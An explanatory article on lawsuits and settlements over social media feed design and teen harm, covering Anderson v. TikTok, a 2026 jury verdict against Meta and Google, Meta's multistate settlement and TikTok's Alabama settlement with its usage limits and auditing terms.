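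A different appeals court took the opposite view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended videos of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Drawing on the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Moody*, the court concluded that if arranging a feed is a company's own speech, the company can't treat a recommendation as someone else's speech when a family sues. On this reasoning, a company that defends its feed against regulation as its own speech is more exposed to lawsuits over what the feed recommends.

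Plaintiffs have since concentrated on design, such as endless feeds, notifications and the recommender, and say less about particular posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found in *K.G.M. v. Meta* that features of the companies' platforms had contributed to a young user's mental-health problems, and held Meta and Google liable for $6 million. Roughly 3,000 related lawsuits were pending in the federal courts. If each of them cost the companies as much, the total would be

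3,000 × $6 million = $18 billion

Many of those plaintiffs would lose or get less, but the figure gives an idea of why a company might prefer to settle.

Meta, which denied the allegations, settled with the states on August 26, 2026, after the trial had begun. The deal is worth up to $17.1 billion, of which about $12 billion is guaranteed. Higher totals include a separate settlement with Texas, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026). Spread over ten years, the guaranteed part is about $1.2 billion a year, less than half a percent of Meta's annual revenue at its current rate.

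The settlement's changes to the product may matter more than the money. For the first five years, people under 18 get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and most of both apps is closed to them from midnight to 6 a.m. Direct messages are exempt, and a verified parent can change the time limit. Teenagers can also make a non-personalized feed their default, and parents who use Meta's supervision tools can require it. These terms change the interface and user settings, but Meta can go on ranking posts as before unless a teenager or parent chooses the non-personalized feed. The deal also leaves infinite scroll in place, as Jennifer King of Stanford University points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

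The remaining $5 billion or so depends largely on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments. If all three adopt comparable safeguards, the daily limit becomes 60 minutes on each platform. This gives Meta a reason to want its rivals regulated.

An auditor approved by both Meta and the states will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data for five years. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations don't otherwise bind the company. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, expects that the states will have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. Carolina Rossini of UMass Amherst told The Indian Express that "Compliance and harm reduction are different questions" and wants independent researchers to measure sleep, well-being and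 compulsive use. Measuring these outcomes would be a far better test than counting the safeguards Meta has switched on, because teenagers may move to direct messages or to another app.

TikTok reached its first settlement with a state, Alabama, in September, days before trial. Khaleej Times' *TikTok faces stricter age checks, new usage limits under Alabama settlement* (2026) reports that the company will pay at least $100 million, and up to $300 million if 40 other attorneys general sign similar agreements. Teenagers in Alabama get a two-hour daily limit and a pause after every 15 minutes. CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns* describes the deal's non-personalized feed as an option, but Attack of the Fanboy's *What the TikTok Alabama settlement changes for teens* reports that the attorney general's office lists it as the new default. A default would replace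 the personalized feed for every teenager in the state who didn't switch back, whereas very few may ever see an optional one.

TikTok has now settled every case chosen for trial against it, including Alabama's, which would have given the public a rare look at how TikTok works. At least 27 other states and thousands of individuals, school districts and local governments are still suing. Meta's settlement likewise ended the states' trial without a ruling on Section 230. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, expects the Section 230 question to reach the federal appeals court for the western states, and possibly the Supreme Court.
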